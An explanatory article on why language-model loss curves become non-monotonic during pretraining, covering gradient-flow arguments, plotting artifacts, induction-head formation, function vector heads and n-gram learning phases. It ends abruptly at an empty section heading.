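# Non-monotonic loss during abrupt capability transitions in transformer pretraining

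## What does a loss curve show, and in what senses can it be non-monotonic?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the initial phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Engineers track its progress with the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts. The loss usually drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Some abilities, however, appear within a short part of training. Around such a transition, the loss may fall faster for a while, or it may rise on particular words while the total keeps falling. Researchers study these departures from the usual curve because they can be a sign that a new mechanism has formed inside the network. Whether a curve is non-monotonic depends on which loss it shows and what its horizontal axis measures.

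### The model and its loss

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds something to that vector, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the stream at the current one. All heads read from and write to the same stream, so a head in a later layer can build on the output of a head in an earlier layer. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

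At the end of the network, the stream is converted into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model gave the actual next token the probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of 10.8 nats, roughly where an untrained network starts.

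The loss in a loss curve is an average of such numbers. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, write it out in two stages: first the mean over many texts at each position, then the mean over positions. With equally long texts this comes to

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(w),

where w stands for all the weights of the network and ℓᵢ for the loss on token i. Training repeats one operation many times: take a batch of text, compute how the loss on it would respond to a small change in each weight, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Researchers who want to study the process afterwards need checkpoints, saved copies of the weights. The Pythia models, an open family that interpretability researchers often use, come with 154 of them each. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give the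 schedule: the initial weights, ten checkpoints at logarithmic spacing up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Anything that comes and goes between two checkpoints leaves no trace in such a record.

A loss curve can plot loss against training progress, position in the context, or model size. A curve over training steps or training tokens shows how one model's loss changes as it learns. A curve over context position shows how a trained model's loss changes as it reads through a text. This loss also falls, since later tokens have more text before them to draw on, and *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in both of the model sizes it examined. When loss is plotted against model size, each point is a different network. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when size is the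 only bottleneck. A jump along that axis means that a bigger model can do something a smaller one cannot, but it does not show whether the bigger model learned it suddenly.

### Three ways to depart from a smooth decline

An upturn is a stretch in which the measured loss rises. If the measured loss is the average, an upturn makes the curve non-monotonic in the ordinary mathematical sense. In *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026), the mean validation loss of a small Llama-style model reached its minimum of 2.80 after about 4 million tokens, then rose to 3.90 by 20 million. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.04 across random seeds, so chance does not explain the rise.

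A bump is non-monotonic in a weaker sense, because the loss keeps falling but at an uneven rate. For example, suppose six checkpoints at equal intervals have losses of 6.0, 5.0, 4.6, 4.4, 3.8 and 3.6. The successive drops are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so progress slows, speeds up, and slows again. The loss is monotonic but its slope is not, which means the curve is not convex. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for older kinds of machine learning, measures the size of monotonicity and convexity violations separately, which seems the right practice here too. The best-known bump in language models accompanies the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that this bump was the only part of training where the loss was not convex.

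Finally, the loss commonly rises on some tokens, or on some task, while the average falls. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked about 320,000 validation tokens through pretraining and sorted them by their loss at the start and end. The loss fell notably on about 26% of the tokens, stayed low on 51%, and ended higher than it began on 12%. Chang and Tu (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, give a reason to doubt that such rises are just noise. Across a million tokens and five separate runs, they found that the loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and that these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run.

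Dahiya and Blondin studied a task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They tested which of the two names the model preferred, so guessing would score 50%. At step 2,000, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, but its accuracy later rose to near-perfect. The model's average loss on a fixed sample of text fell throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

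In that result, the model got worse at choosing between two names. At the low point, it gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.0118 over the whole vocabulary, far more than an untrained model would, so the ordinary loss on "Mary" had probably improved since the start of training. The loss that rose was the one computed over the two names alone. It equals ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The mean of d was −0.753, so the mean two-way loss was at least 1.14 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Because two reasonable measures of one task can move in opposite directions, a claim that a model "got worse" during training should include the exact quantity measured.

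Averaging can hide abrupt changes in loss even when no token's loss rises. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted the loss on each validation token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a drop between two flat parts. The average of these fits closely matched the smooth validation curve. The timing of the drop varied much more between tokens than its shape did. The slope of the average loss is the mean of the slopes for individual tokens, so drops at different times average out to a gradual decline, and a bump appears in the average only if many drops coincide.

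### Why a token's loss can rise when the average cannot

Calculus makes the difference between the average and its parts exact. Gradient flow is an idealisation of training in which the weights move continuously downhill on one fixed loss:

dw/dt = −∇L.

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. By the chain rule,

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −|∇L|².

A squared length is never negative, so L can fall or stand still and can never rise. For a single token the same rule gives

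dℓᵢ/dt = ∇ℓᵢ · dw/dt = −∇ℓᵢ · ∇L.

A small gradient step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on an individual token. This happens when the token's own gradient points more than 90 degrees away from the average gradient, because the dot product of the two is then negative.

A network with one weight might be trained on three tokens whose losses have slopes of 3, 3 and −1 with respect to that weight. The average slope is 5/3. Under gradient flow on the average loss, the three losses change at rates of −5, −5 and +5/3, and the average changes at −25/9, or about −2.8. The third token's loss rises because the shared weight moves in the direction that lowers the other two.

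Because ∇L is the mean of the token gradients, the rate of change of token i's loss is a sum of terms −(1/N) ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ, one for each token j. The term with j = i can only lower that loss. Each other term is the effect on token i of training on token j. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives this quantity for reinforcement learning under the name gradient interference. The average of ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ over all pairs is |∇L|², and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses this identity to interpret the speed at which the loss falls as a measure of how well the examples agree.

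The loss curve can still have bumps under gradient flow. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to time gives d²L/dt² = 2 ∇L · H∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The loss curve is convex in time as long as the loss surface curves upward along the direction of travel. Where the surface curves downward, the loss falls faster over time, without having to rise at any point.

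Real training breaks the assumptions in several places.

Loss can rise during training because gradient steps have a finite size. On a one-dimensional bowl with curvature S, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. Once S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last one did, and the loss climbs. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an image transformer trained with η = 0.01, whose largest curvature reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900. Oscillations grew and the loss went up, then the curvature fell back below the threshold and the oscillations shrank. The loss was non-monotonic over short periods but still decreased over long ones. Each step used the whole training set, so sampling noise played no part.

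Pretraining is noisy because each step follows the gradient on one batch, which only approximates ∇L. The training loss also moves up and down because some batches contain harder text than others. Measuring the loss on a fixed held-out sample removes the variation caused by batch difficulty, but not the variation caused by noisy steps.

The usual optimizer, Adam, does not follow the gradient exactly either, because it rescales the step for each weight and averages recent gradients. Rescaling by positive factors cannot by itself make L rise in continuous time, though it can change which tokens' losses rise. Averaging can make L rise, since a direction that was downhill some steps ago may be uphill now. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that Adam's average path in a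 one-layer toy model still behaved like gradient flow when the learning rate was small enough. They leave the reason as an open question.

Finally, the plotted loss is often not the loss being minimized. Under gradient flow, a test loss changes at the rate −∇L_test · ∇L_train, which has the same form as the rate for a single token and can be positive for the same reason. The two gradients nearly agree on fresh text from the same source, but they can differ on other text or after many passes over a small dataset. A rise in the average loss, including a brief, sharp loss spike, therefore needs one of the explanations listed here, whereas a rise in the loss on one token can occur even in ideal training.

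### What a logarithmic axis does

Training runs span several orders of magnitude, so many plots show tokens on a logarithmic axis. This can create the look of a transition. Consider a loss that decays exponentially with the number of training tokens n:

L = 3 + 4 exp(−n/τ).

Suppose the loss after an amount of training n is L(n) = L∞ + 4 exp(−n/τ). Plotted against n, the curve is convex everywhere, falling fastest at the start and more slowly from then on. Its slope against ln n is n times its slope against n, with a magnitude of 4(n/τ) exp(−n/τ). This is 0.36 at n = 0.1τ, rises to a maximum of 1.47 at n = τ, and falls to 0.13 at n = 5τ. On a logarithmic axis, the curve therefore looks like a plateau, a sudden drop and another plateau, although nothing in training changed at n = τ.

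A power law, by contrast, has no steep middle on either axis. For L = 3 + 4n^(−1/3), with n in any convenient unit, the slope against ln n has magnitude (4/3)n^(−1/3), which shrinks steadily from 1.33 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 10 and 0.29 at n = 100. Power laws are also the usual description of pretraining loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their learning curves with one "after an initial transient period", and Liu and colleagues fitted the Pythia models with a constant plus a power of training time whose exponent was close to 1/3. The fit is not perfect everywhere, and *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* reports larger errors when using a plain power law to predict later test loss. Still, a steep middle on a logarithmic axis shows that the loss has departed from a power law, without showing that learning sped up.

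For a falling loss the implication runs one way. In terms of u = ln n,

d²L/du² = n² d²L/dn² + n dL/dn,

and the last term is negative whenever the loss falls. A stretch that is concave against n is therefore concave against ln n as well, while the reverse can fail, as the exponential shows. To establish a bump one has to look at the linear axis, or at the drops over equal numbers of tokens.

A linear axis, however, compresses early events until they almost disappear. Stella Biderman, who worked on the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX and posts as BlancheMinerva, describes this problem in *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?* A well-known plot by Kaplan and colleagues has two apparent phase transitions, one just before 100 million tokens and one just before a billion, but her own curve had neither. GPT-NeoX trained on 400 billion tokens, so both fell within the first 0.25% of the run,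 and she logged her first loss value at step 300, after almost a billion tokens. This explains why her plot lacked the two features, but not whether they are real accelerations or artifacts of plotting an exponential on a logarithmic axis.

Loss can also be plotted against measures of training progress other than steps or tokens. If the optimizer makes larger updates for a while, the loss falls faster per step even though the way the network learns has not changed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how models acquire syntax, tested for this by replotting its transition against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled. The change remained abrupt on every axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a phase transition in physics is "not merely a steep curve".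 It reserves the term for changes with a measurable statistic that separates the two regimes and is linked to the mechanism, such as a score for the circuit itself.

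## What happens to the loss while induction heads form?

The bump that accompanies induction heads comes early in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 decoder-only transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the loss fell faster, the model began to make much better use of earlier text, and induction heads appeared within the same short window. Experiments on small models give good evidence that the heads cause the other two changes. It is less clear that they also explain how large models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and most later evidence suggests that other heads matter more.

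### The two-head circuit

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace", with each name a single token, and later "Ada" again, the head raises the probability that the next token is "Lovelace".

A single attention head in the first layer cannot do this. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. In the first layer, a key reflects only the token at its own position. A head there can find the earlier "Ada", but the key at "Lovelace" holds no information about what came before it. The circuit therefore uses two heads in different layers:

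1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes what it finds into the residual stream. The stream at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from that stream, so its key at "Lovelace" includes "preceded by Ada". Building one head's keys from another head's output is called key composition.
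3. At the second "Ada", the query matches this key and the head attends to "Lovelace". This step is prefix matching.
4. The head writes a vector into the stream that raises the logit of the token it attends to. This step is copying.

The circuit works for any A and B because it does not store a table of word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. A head qualifies if it does both prefix matching and copying on these sequences. To score prefix matching, they repeat 25 random tokens four times and average the attention to the correct earlier positions.

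In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of this description in two-layer models. His group replaced the previous-token head's attention with attention to exactly the previous position, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) avoided about 65% of the increase, and adding matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%, leaving about a quarter of its attention's contribution unexplained. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another form of the circuit, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Ada" and the induction head attends one place further along.

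### A steeper fall, not a rise

The bump is a shoulder in the loss curve, not a rise in the loss. Just before the steep part, the loss lies above the convex curve one would draw between the two ends. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, have no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper networks first separate from the one-layer curve at the bump. Olsson and colleagues also list an unexplained loss spike in one six-layer model.

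The paper puts the window in which induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. It also gives a range of 1 to 3 billion for its small models, which have one to six layers and trained on about 10 billion tokens.

They say that the window does not match any scheduled change in the training settings. This is not quite true for the small models, whose learning rate was still warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models, which show no bump, trained on the same schedule and the same data in the same order, so neither the schedule nor the data can produce the bump on its own. The transition also appeared when they trained on a different dataset made up only of books.

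Olsson and colleagues measure how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th. This in-context learning score was between 0 and −0.15 nats before the transition and about −0.4 nats afterwards. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the correct token was therefore at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th before the transition, and about 1.5 times as high after it.

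The two positions are arbitrary, so the authors also plotted the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the token's position i. This shows how much the model gains from a given percentage increase in context, wherever in the text it happens. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50. Afterwards it kept improving well beyond that point. The score is the integral of this derivative:

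L(500) − L(50) = ∫ (dL/d ln i) d ln i, taken from i = 50 to i = 500.

That range covers 3.3 doublings of context, so a score of −0.4 means an average gain of 0.12 nats per doubling, compared with less than 0.05 before the window.

The transition is visible in the average loss partly because it affects many tokens, whereas most abilities that appear during training affect too few to move the curve. The average covers tokens at random positions in 512-token texts, and about 90% of those positions come after the 50th, where extra context had helped little before the transition.

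After the window the score hardly changes, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models may still be better at using context, because most of their advantage over small models arises within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. The loss at token 50 also keeps falling during training, so the same score later on is measured from a lower loss and may come from different mechanisms.

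A better score doesn't always mean better predictions either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a looped model, which reuses a block of layers and so has only 28 distinct ones. The looped model's loss fell further between early and late tokens, partly because it started higher, and it was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

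### A change in which tokens improve

The average loss can fall faster because all tokens are improving faster or because a different set of tokens has started to improve. To tell these apart, Olsson and colleagues picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on those tokens for every saved snapshot of each model. They represented each snapshot as a vector of 10,000 losses, whose mean is one point on the model's loss curve. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted how each model moved along the first two during training.

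The paths of all models with more than one layer turn sharply within the same window, while the one-layer path does not. The turn shows that the mix of improvements across tokens changed, since faster improvement in the same proportions would only have moved each model more quickly along its old path. In a sample passage, most of the change was in repeated text, where predictions got better if a sequence continued as before and worse if it did not. The order of model sizes by speed of improvement also flips during this period. Hoogland and colleagues later divided the bump into two stages.

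### Evidence that the heads cause the bump

Timing alone is weak evidence, especially for the large models. Each small model has 200 saved copies, but each large one has only 14 or 15, taken at steps that double each time. For the large-series models with up to 16 layers, the relevant copies fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one lies inside the window, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

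A change to the architecture provides a better test. If the transition depends on induction heads, a one-layer model should go through it once a single layer can do induction. The obstacle is that a first-layer key holds nothing about the preceding token, so Olsson and colleagues mixed that information in directly:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁.

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, k′ⱼ is the "smeared" key that replaces it, and α is a number learned separately for each head. The function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. When the fraction is 1, the head works as usual. When it is lower, the key at "Lovelace" partly reflects "Ada", so a query for "Ada" can match it without help from another head. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the transition, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

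"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" raises the main alternative explanation, which is that models might learn at this point how to combine layers in general. This could produce induction heads together with other mechanisms that use context. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so the smeared-key result shows that a model can go through the transition without this general skill. The result does not settle what happens in large models, which have many more heads. Other combinations of heads could form at the same time and contribute as much as induction does. The paper concludes only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in the score.

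They also ablated, or removed, heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In their main version, they ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns held at their recorded values. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads from the start of the transition until the end of training.

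Each ablation was also compared with the change in the losses on the 10,000 tokens from the start to the end of the window, to see whether removing a head moved the losses in the same direction. Removing induction heads moved them in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the transition.

This method credits the induction head with the previous-token head's work as well as its own, because the attention patterns were fixed and the induction head kept attending to the right place even when the previous-token head was removed. Removing most other heads improved the score. A proposed explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from context or in other ways, and context helps more once the other ways are damaged. Two exceptions remain unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had a similar "undoing" effect. In the six-layer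 model with MLPs, the layers that process each position separately, removing one induction head changed the score in the wrong direction.

Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as strong evidence in attention-only models, but as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models with MLPs. They had no ablations for their large models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

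In a later experiment, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained one-billion-parameter models while excluding from the loss every token that an induction head could predict. If "Ada Lovelace" had already occurred in the context, the second "Lovelace" did not count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the masked model with 13.3%. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the number of excluded tokens does not explain the difference.

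The masked model never showed the sudden improvement in predicting late tokens relative to early ones. The ordinary model did not show it either when the measurement included only tokens that copying could not predict. At least in these models, then, the abrupt part of the transition consists mostly of learning to copy, and other uses of context develop more gradually.

At step 5,000 the masked model had a validation loss of 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. Some of this gap must come from the masked model being rewarded for avoiding repetition, because among the tokens that still counted toward its training loss, "Ada" was never followed by a word that had followed it before. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much copying alone lowers the loss.

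### Whether induction heads explain few-shot learning

"In-context learning" also commonly refers to few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. The correct capital may not appear in the prompt, so copying from the prompt is not enough.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads could still be responsible for few-shot learning if they match and copy meanings as well as exact tokens. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the test on random tokens and also performed more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words in translations of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on the categories of the two words, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the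 right type. Because these examples were hand-picked, they make the idea plausible but don't show how much of few-shot learning such heads account for.

The main challenge comes from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, extracted from the outputs of certain attention heads. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. To find the heads responsible, the authors shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured the effect on the correct answer y:

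S(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y].

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average on intact prompts, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. A head with a high score carries information about which task to perform.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The scores are still correlated, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. The ablations were therefore repeated with the top heads of the other group protected. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop.

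The result was reversed for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues thus comes from using one name for two different abilities. Their evidence that induction heads drive the change in loss can be sound even if few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads.

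Protecting heads with high scores on both measures may decide the issue by definition, since these might be exactly the abstract induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, and the method would count them as function vector heads. This concern is reasonable for the models with some overlap, but weaker for the seven with none, because in those models the protection makes no difference until more than 2% of heads have been removed.

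Another concern is redundancy: if several heads can do the same job, removing a few may have little effect even when the job is important. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests induction heads on repeated random text, where their role is certain. It reports that removing a model's five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain on this text, depending on the model. The loss was only 4.7% for GPT-2 medium and 3.6% for GPT-2 large. A small effect from removing a few heads in a large model is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads, so redundancy is a less likely explanation of their result, though still a possible one.

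*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head from small open models clearly reduced copying in some of them but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage.

Some evidence does favour a role for induction heads in few-shot tasks. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. With ordinary training data, average scores on a set of simple few-shot tasks fell by 15–23%. Removing the same number of random heads changed scores by anywhere from a 4% fall to a 17% rise, which suggests the measurements are fairly noisy. They also did not exclude function vector heads from the removal, so some of the damage may have come from losing heads that serve both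 functions.

Their main experiment fits less well with a simple link between copying and few-shot learning. They added short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, to the training data. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more widespread, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better on the simple few-shot tasks. The added sequences replaced some natural text, which may partly explain these results.

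### A possible role as precursors

Induction heads might matter for few-shot learning during training even if the finished model relies on other heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models, which train for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), close to the window that Olsson and colleagues found. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did, and kept rising gradually.

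Many of the later function vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The paper reports no heads that changed in the opposite direction. It favors the conjecture that induction is a simpler first version of the function vector mechanism. It also considers whether these heads combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still substantially hurt performance, which is evidence against this second explanation. But some of those heads had low induction scores throughout training, which is also a problem for the first conjecture because they had no visible induction stage.

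The masked training of Şahin and colleagues is close to the experiment needed to test this conjecture. Function vector heads still developed in their masked model and remained important for few-shot tasks. Across 34 tasks that require an answer beyond copying, the masked model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples with the same answer as the test case, the masked model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Some of this advantage may be an artefact, because training a model to avoid repetition helps it when the right answer never appears in the examples. But few-shot ability also emerged at about the same time in both models on this test, which such an artefact would not obviously explain.

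This makes it unlikely that few-shot learning requires the abrupt transition, but it could still require some induction. By the end of training, the masked model still had about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random tokens, and it had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. The main results also come from only one run per condition, with two supplementary runs.

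Part of the difficulty is that induction heads and function vector heads may each include more than one kind of head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from "concept" induction heads that copy whole words. The token heads are vital for repeating nonsense, and without them models paraphrase text they would otherwise copy exactly. The concept heads handle tasks such as translating words, which fit the earlier idea of abstract induction better than the standard test on random tokens does. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) similarly divides function vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If the cancellers work against the writers, removing both together would show only their net effect.

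The balance also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues removed heads with high induction scores from models with up to 3 billion parameters. This harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in models that reuse layers, or that grow deeper during training by duplicating layers, than in an ordinary model. Function vector heads were still important in these models. In the models that grew, duplicating layers also duplicated their induction heads, so most of the strong induction heads at the end of training descended from heads that were already strong early on.

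## Why do some tokens become harder to predict while the model improves?

Olsson and colleagues saw copying both help and hurt prediction in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The name "Dursleys" recurs there, and the model reads "The Dursleys" as four tokens ending in "leys". While induction heads form, the loss on a repeated "leys" drops sharply because the model can now copy how the name continued before. During the same period of training, the loss on "Potter" rises at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so the model now predicts a "D".

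This can happen even if the model has forgotten nothing about the word "Potter". Its probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, so raising the probability of "D" lowers the total probability of the other tokens.

### The price of copying

A hypothetical example shows why training favours copying even though it makes some tokens harder to predict. Suppose a model gives the earlier continuation and some other token a probability of 0.02 each. It then learns to combine copying, with a weight of 0.6, and its old prediction, with a weight of 0.4. The earlier continuation now has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.608, so if it recurs, its loss falls from 3.91 nats to 0.50. The other token's probability falls to 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, so if that token comes instead, its loss rises from 3.91 nats to 4.83. Every token other than the copied one has the same rise of −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, however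 likely it was before.

If the earlier continuation recurs in a fraction r of cases, the average loss changes by

ΔL = −3.41 r + 0.92 (1 − r).

This is negative once r exceeds about 0.21, so copying can be wrong almost four times out of five and still lower the average loss. The 21% threshold comes from these invented numbers, and only experiments can show how reliable repetition has to be before a real model starts copying.

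The weight of 0.6 is also too high for most values of r. If p is the old probability of the earlier continuation, the weight that minimises the average loss is

λ* = (r − p) / (1 − p),

which makes the continuation's new probability exactly r. If it recurs 30% of the time, the best weight is 0.29, and the loss on other tokens rises by 0.34 nats. A model that uses 0.6 makes them pay 0.92. The first 0.34 nats are a lasting cost of the rule, since a perfectly calibrated model would pay them too. The other 0.58 come from overuse, and further training can remove them. Even the overconfident model does better than one that never copies, by 0.38 nats on average, so training can easily pass through a period of overuse on its way to the right weight.

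The lasting part of the increase in loss can also shrink if the model learns when to copy. Any surname can follow "Mrs", but few tokens are likely after "D" and "urs". If the model copies less after "Mrs" than after "urs", its predictions of "Potter" worsen less, and it keeps most of its improvement on "leys". Some of the increase remains where the context doesn't distinguish cases in which copying helps from those in which it hurts.

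### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Tokens get worse for a similar reason well before induction heads appear. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a body of text. A unigram model ignores context and goes by overall frequency, and a bigram model looks at one preceding word. Suppose a network moves from exact unigram predictions to exact bigram predictions. Its loss on word x after word c then changes by

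Δℓ = −ln [ p(x | c) / p(x) ].

Averaged over text, Δℓ equals minus the mutual information between neighbouring words. Mutual information is never negative, so the average loss cannot rise. But Δℓ is positive for every pair that occurs less often than it would if its two words were independent, so even an ideal learner gets worse at predicting the second word of those pairs at this step.

The loss on the second "is" in "What the problem is is unclear" can rise and then fall, even though each stage of training predicts text better overall than the one before. The probabilities here are again invented. A unigram model might give the word 0.01, a loss of 4.6 nats, because "is" is common. A bigram model might give it 0.0005, a loss of 7.6, because "is" rarely follows another "is". A model that uses the whole phrase might give it 0.3, a loss of 1.2. If the text instead contains a typing error such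 as "the the", the loss on the second word also rises at the bigram stage, but it stays high because a longer context doesn't make the error much more likely.

Real models pass through these stages. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of four language models first approached plain word frequencies and then moved away from them. Chang and Tu saw the same pattern in the text their models generated. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". Across their five runs, the models' token losses were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

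Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran the broadest test in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 saved models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 78,000 words in sentences that did not occur in the training data. The set included Mamba and RWKV models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. In all of them, the correlation between model predictions and n-gram probabilities peaked in order of increasing n. This sequence therefore probably does not depend on anything specific to attention heads.

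They also fitted the models' log-probabilities with a regression on three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. In the first phase, the weight on frequency climbed steeply while the weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and in the third both leveled off. The three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance at the peak of the frequency effect, depending on the model, and at least half of it late in training, even in the largest models. The fit indicates that losses in the second phase should rise on words that are common in general but unlikely after the words just before them, though it does not show that a network computes n-grams internally.

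It is less clear why models learn to use shorter contexts first. The usual explanation is that networks prefer simple patterns, but *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, points out that they may just learn frequent patterns first. These explanations are hard to tell apart in text because a word pair occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it.

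### A rise and recovery on artificial text

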